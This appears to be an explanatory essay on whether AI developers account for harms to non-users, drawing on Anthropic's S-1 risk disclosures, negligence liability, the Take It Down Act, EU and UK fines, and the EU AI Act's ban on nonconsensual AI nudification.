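Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, before a planned sale of shares. About 90 pages of the filing cover risks that could affect Anthropic's "reputation and brand, business, financial condition, and results of operations", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

In the passages that reporters quoted, Anthropic usually describes harm to other people as a cause of loss to itself. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would be harmed if bad actors used its models to cause damage. The company also said that models developing faster than its safety measures could lead to more safety incidents, regulation and reputational harm. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant &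 Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* describes a similar warning about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for a user. If an agent hurts someone, Anthropic could face large and unpredictable legal claims.

Some warnings do describe harms to other people in their own right, but only harms to humanity or society as a whole. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's statement that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and a warning that AI could concentrate power and wealth in ways that "erode trust, harm society, and destabilize the geopolitical order". Neither passage covers losses to individuals, such as a retired person who loses $8,000.

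*Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) argues that Anthropic should also publish a "Public Risk Statement" about harms to people other than investors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' interests against the public's. Delaware law requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct materially affects. Chakravorti has some stake in the idea, because he helped create a register of AI harms that could be used in such a statement.

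A prospectus exists to warn investors, so the focus on Anthropic's own losses in its prospectus is not good evidence that the company cares only about those losses. Anthropic discusses harm to others in its other publications. But the prospectus carries legal liability for misstatements, and developers are not required to publish an equivalent document telling non-users what their products may do to them.

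### Liability and its limits

If victims can sue, the developer bears some of the external cost. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed a test for negligence similar to an expected-harm calculation. A defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the loss it would have prevented multiplied by the size of that loss. In the voice-cloning example, the check costs $2 million and prevents an expected $8 million in losses, so a developer that left it out would be negligent under this test.

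The 15-year-old probably doesn't know whose tool her classmate used. To win compensation, she would also have to show that the developer's carelessness contributed to her injury, and courts are often reluctant to hold a company responsible for a crime somebody else committed with its product. Suppose one victim in 20 can identify the developer, one in five of those sues, and half of those who sue win full compensation. The developer would then pay for 0.5% of the harm, far below the 25% at which the consent check would pay for itself.

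A US law, Section 230, also largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post. Allmendinger and colleagues give this as one reason fraud seldom becomes a cost to the company. The law covers information that someone else provides, so it is a weaker defence for a picture that the company's own model made.

Liability can also discourage developers from writing down severity estimates. An internal memo with an estimate of 1,000 frauds a year would help a victim prove that the company foresaw them. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". This may be partly why developers publish so few estimates of harm to non-users, though they could also have commercial reasons.

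A company can't pay more than it has. If a developer worth $50 billion causes $500 billion in damage, others bear at least 90% of the loss, whatever a court decides. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Making developers liable for more of the harm their products cause can keep beneficial products off the market, because developers receive only part of the benefit. A patient who regains her voice through a voice-cloning tool may value it at far more than she pays. If the developer had to pay for every fraud but earned only a small fee from each patient, it might withhold a tool that did more good than harm.

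### Removal duties and fines

The US Take It Down Act regulates platforms rather than the tools that make fake images. A platform must remove a non-consensual intimate image and any duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request, as Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains. People who post such images can face criminal penalties. Platforms had until May 19, 2026 to set up a process for removal requests, according to the FTC (2026), which enforces this part of the Act. A platform can owe $53,088 per violation.

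The penalty gives platforms a strong reason to act on requests. If a removal costs $50 in staff time, ignoring the request makes sense only if the chance of a penalty is below one in a thousand. But the Act gives a developer much less reason to prevent the image. Suppose a company owns both a social network and a photo editor, and the editor produces 73,000 sexualised images a year. If victims find and report 1% of them, removing those images costs $36,500, or 50 cents for each image the editor made, no matter how badly the victims were hurt.

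If the editor and the network belong to different companies, the editor's developer may pay nothing. The FTC has also warned some toolmakers, sending letters to 12 websites that offered "nudify" tools, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*.

The Act also puts other people's lawful posts at risk. A platform may be liable for leaving up an unlawful image, but not for removing a lawful one by mistake. An article in the National Law Review reports that critics worry this encourages platforms to remove too much.

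European and British regulators can impose much larger fines. Allmendinger and colleagues list maximums of 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, under Britain's Online Safety Act, and 6% of worldwide revenue under the EU's Digital Services Act. These limits depend on the size of the company rather than the harm. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, a 1% chance of a 10% fine is an expected cost of $10 million, which would justify the $2 million consent check if the check removed that chance.

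When some cases go unnoticed, a fine has to be larger than the harm to make a developer treat harm to others as its own. *Crime and Punishment* (1968), by the economist Gary Becker, analysed this trade-off between the size of a penalty and the chance of receiving it. If a company paid only for the 4.8% of frauds that victims report, it would have to pay about $167,000 for each reported fraud of $8,000 to cover the full harm. Whoever sets the fine therefore has to estimate both severity and under-reporting, and a regulator may be no better at this than the developer.

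### The EU ban on "nudification"

A fine that matches the harm still lets a company continue if the activity is profitable enough. Suppose fake nudes earn a developer €30 million a year and a regulator fines it €10 million for the harm. The developer can pay and keep €20 million. Many people would find that unacceptable even if €10 million matched the harm, because they don't think a company should be able to buy permission to harm people this way.

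Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited selling, supplying or using an AI system that generates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A separate provision covers child sexual abuse material.

Under the ban, a developer no longer has to decide how bad a fake nude is, or whether the benefit to millions of satisfied users outweighs the harm to the people depicted. The ban doesn't require victims to show distress, so it also covers people who never learn that an image of them exists. It is an absolute limit like one a developer could set for itself, except that the developer can't relax it when a competitor releases a more permissive tool.

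Developers still have to do some estimating for general photo editors, which can make fake nudes although most people use them for other things. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, explains that providers need "adequate technical safeguards", such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. Someone still has to decide whether a filter that blocks 98% of attempts is adequate if the other 2% comes to 200 images a day. The developer can skip the severity estimate, but it needs to know how often its filters fail.

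The ban's wording also leaves its boundary unclear, because a realistic picture that puts a woman in a bikini may not show her intimate parts. Many of the images that Grok's users made in January 2026 were like this. The developer still has to judge for itself how severe the harm is from pictures that fall just outside the ban.

The EU enforces the ban with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company that cared only about money could multiply the fine by the chance of receiving it and treat the result as the price of breaking the ban. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, offers some evidence that people respond to fines this way. When day-care centres in Haifa began fining parents who collected their children late, lateness roughly doubled, apparently because parents felt they were now paying for the extra time. But that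 fine was small, and a large company facing a penalty of 7% of turnover is in a very different position.

The EU's ban on AI nudification puts less pressure on small, anonymous websites. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported the day after the ban took effect that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge enforcement, but the ban may mainly deter large developers with European revenue to lose, whose products can reach many more people.

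The ban covers only one of the three test cases, fake nudes of people who haven't consented. These have almost no legitimate use, so prohibiting them takes little away from other users. Voice cloning and text generation have many good uses, so developers and regulators still have to weigh their harms against those uses. Banning voice cloning, for example, would take a synthetic voice away from people who have lost their own.

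### Do reputation and lawsuits already do this?

A developer might reply that it already has good reason to count harm to non-users, because any serious harm eventually costs the company money. Scandals drive away customers and staff, victims sue, and regulators investigate. On this view, financial materiality is enough, because investors will eventually care about any harm that matters to victims.

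Allmendinger and colleagues give three examples of companies that changed their products under this kind of pressure. The robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Snap added safeguards to its chatbot, My AI. OpenAI's decision to hold back its voice cloner may be another, since no law required it.

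But Snap's chatbot and Facebook's face recognition mainly affected the companies' own users, who knew which company to blame. Only the Cruise case clearly involved a non-user, a pedestrian whom one of its cars dragged along a San Francisco street. The car was still at the scene, so nobody had to work out whose product it was, and California could suspend the company's permits. For the 15-year-old and the retired person, someone would have to work out whose product was involved, and there is no permit for a regulator to suspend.

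The disclosure figures also count against the reply. If serious harms reliably became costs, one would expect companies to start warning investors about them over time. But the share of social system harms that went undisclosed has only fallen from 99% before 2024 to 96% since. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk type before only 8 of its 150 incidents, perhaps because no single incident was large enough to affect a company of its size. However, the study can't rule out that some of these harms cost companies money without being mentioned in their filings.

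The evidence for fraud is more mixed. Companies that had not disclosed the risk type before a fraud incident did so afterwards in 25% of cases, compared with 9% for all incidents. Outside pressure seems to affect companies in some fraud cases, but only after the release decision has been made and someone has lost money.

Concern for its reputation can also lead a developer to prioritize the wrong harms. Bryan Cranston's union and Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate could negotiate with OpenAI about Sora on their behalf. A developer that judged severity by likely headlines would protect well-known people first, although a private person may find it harder to convince an employer or classmate that a video is fake.
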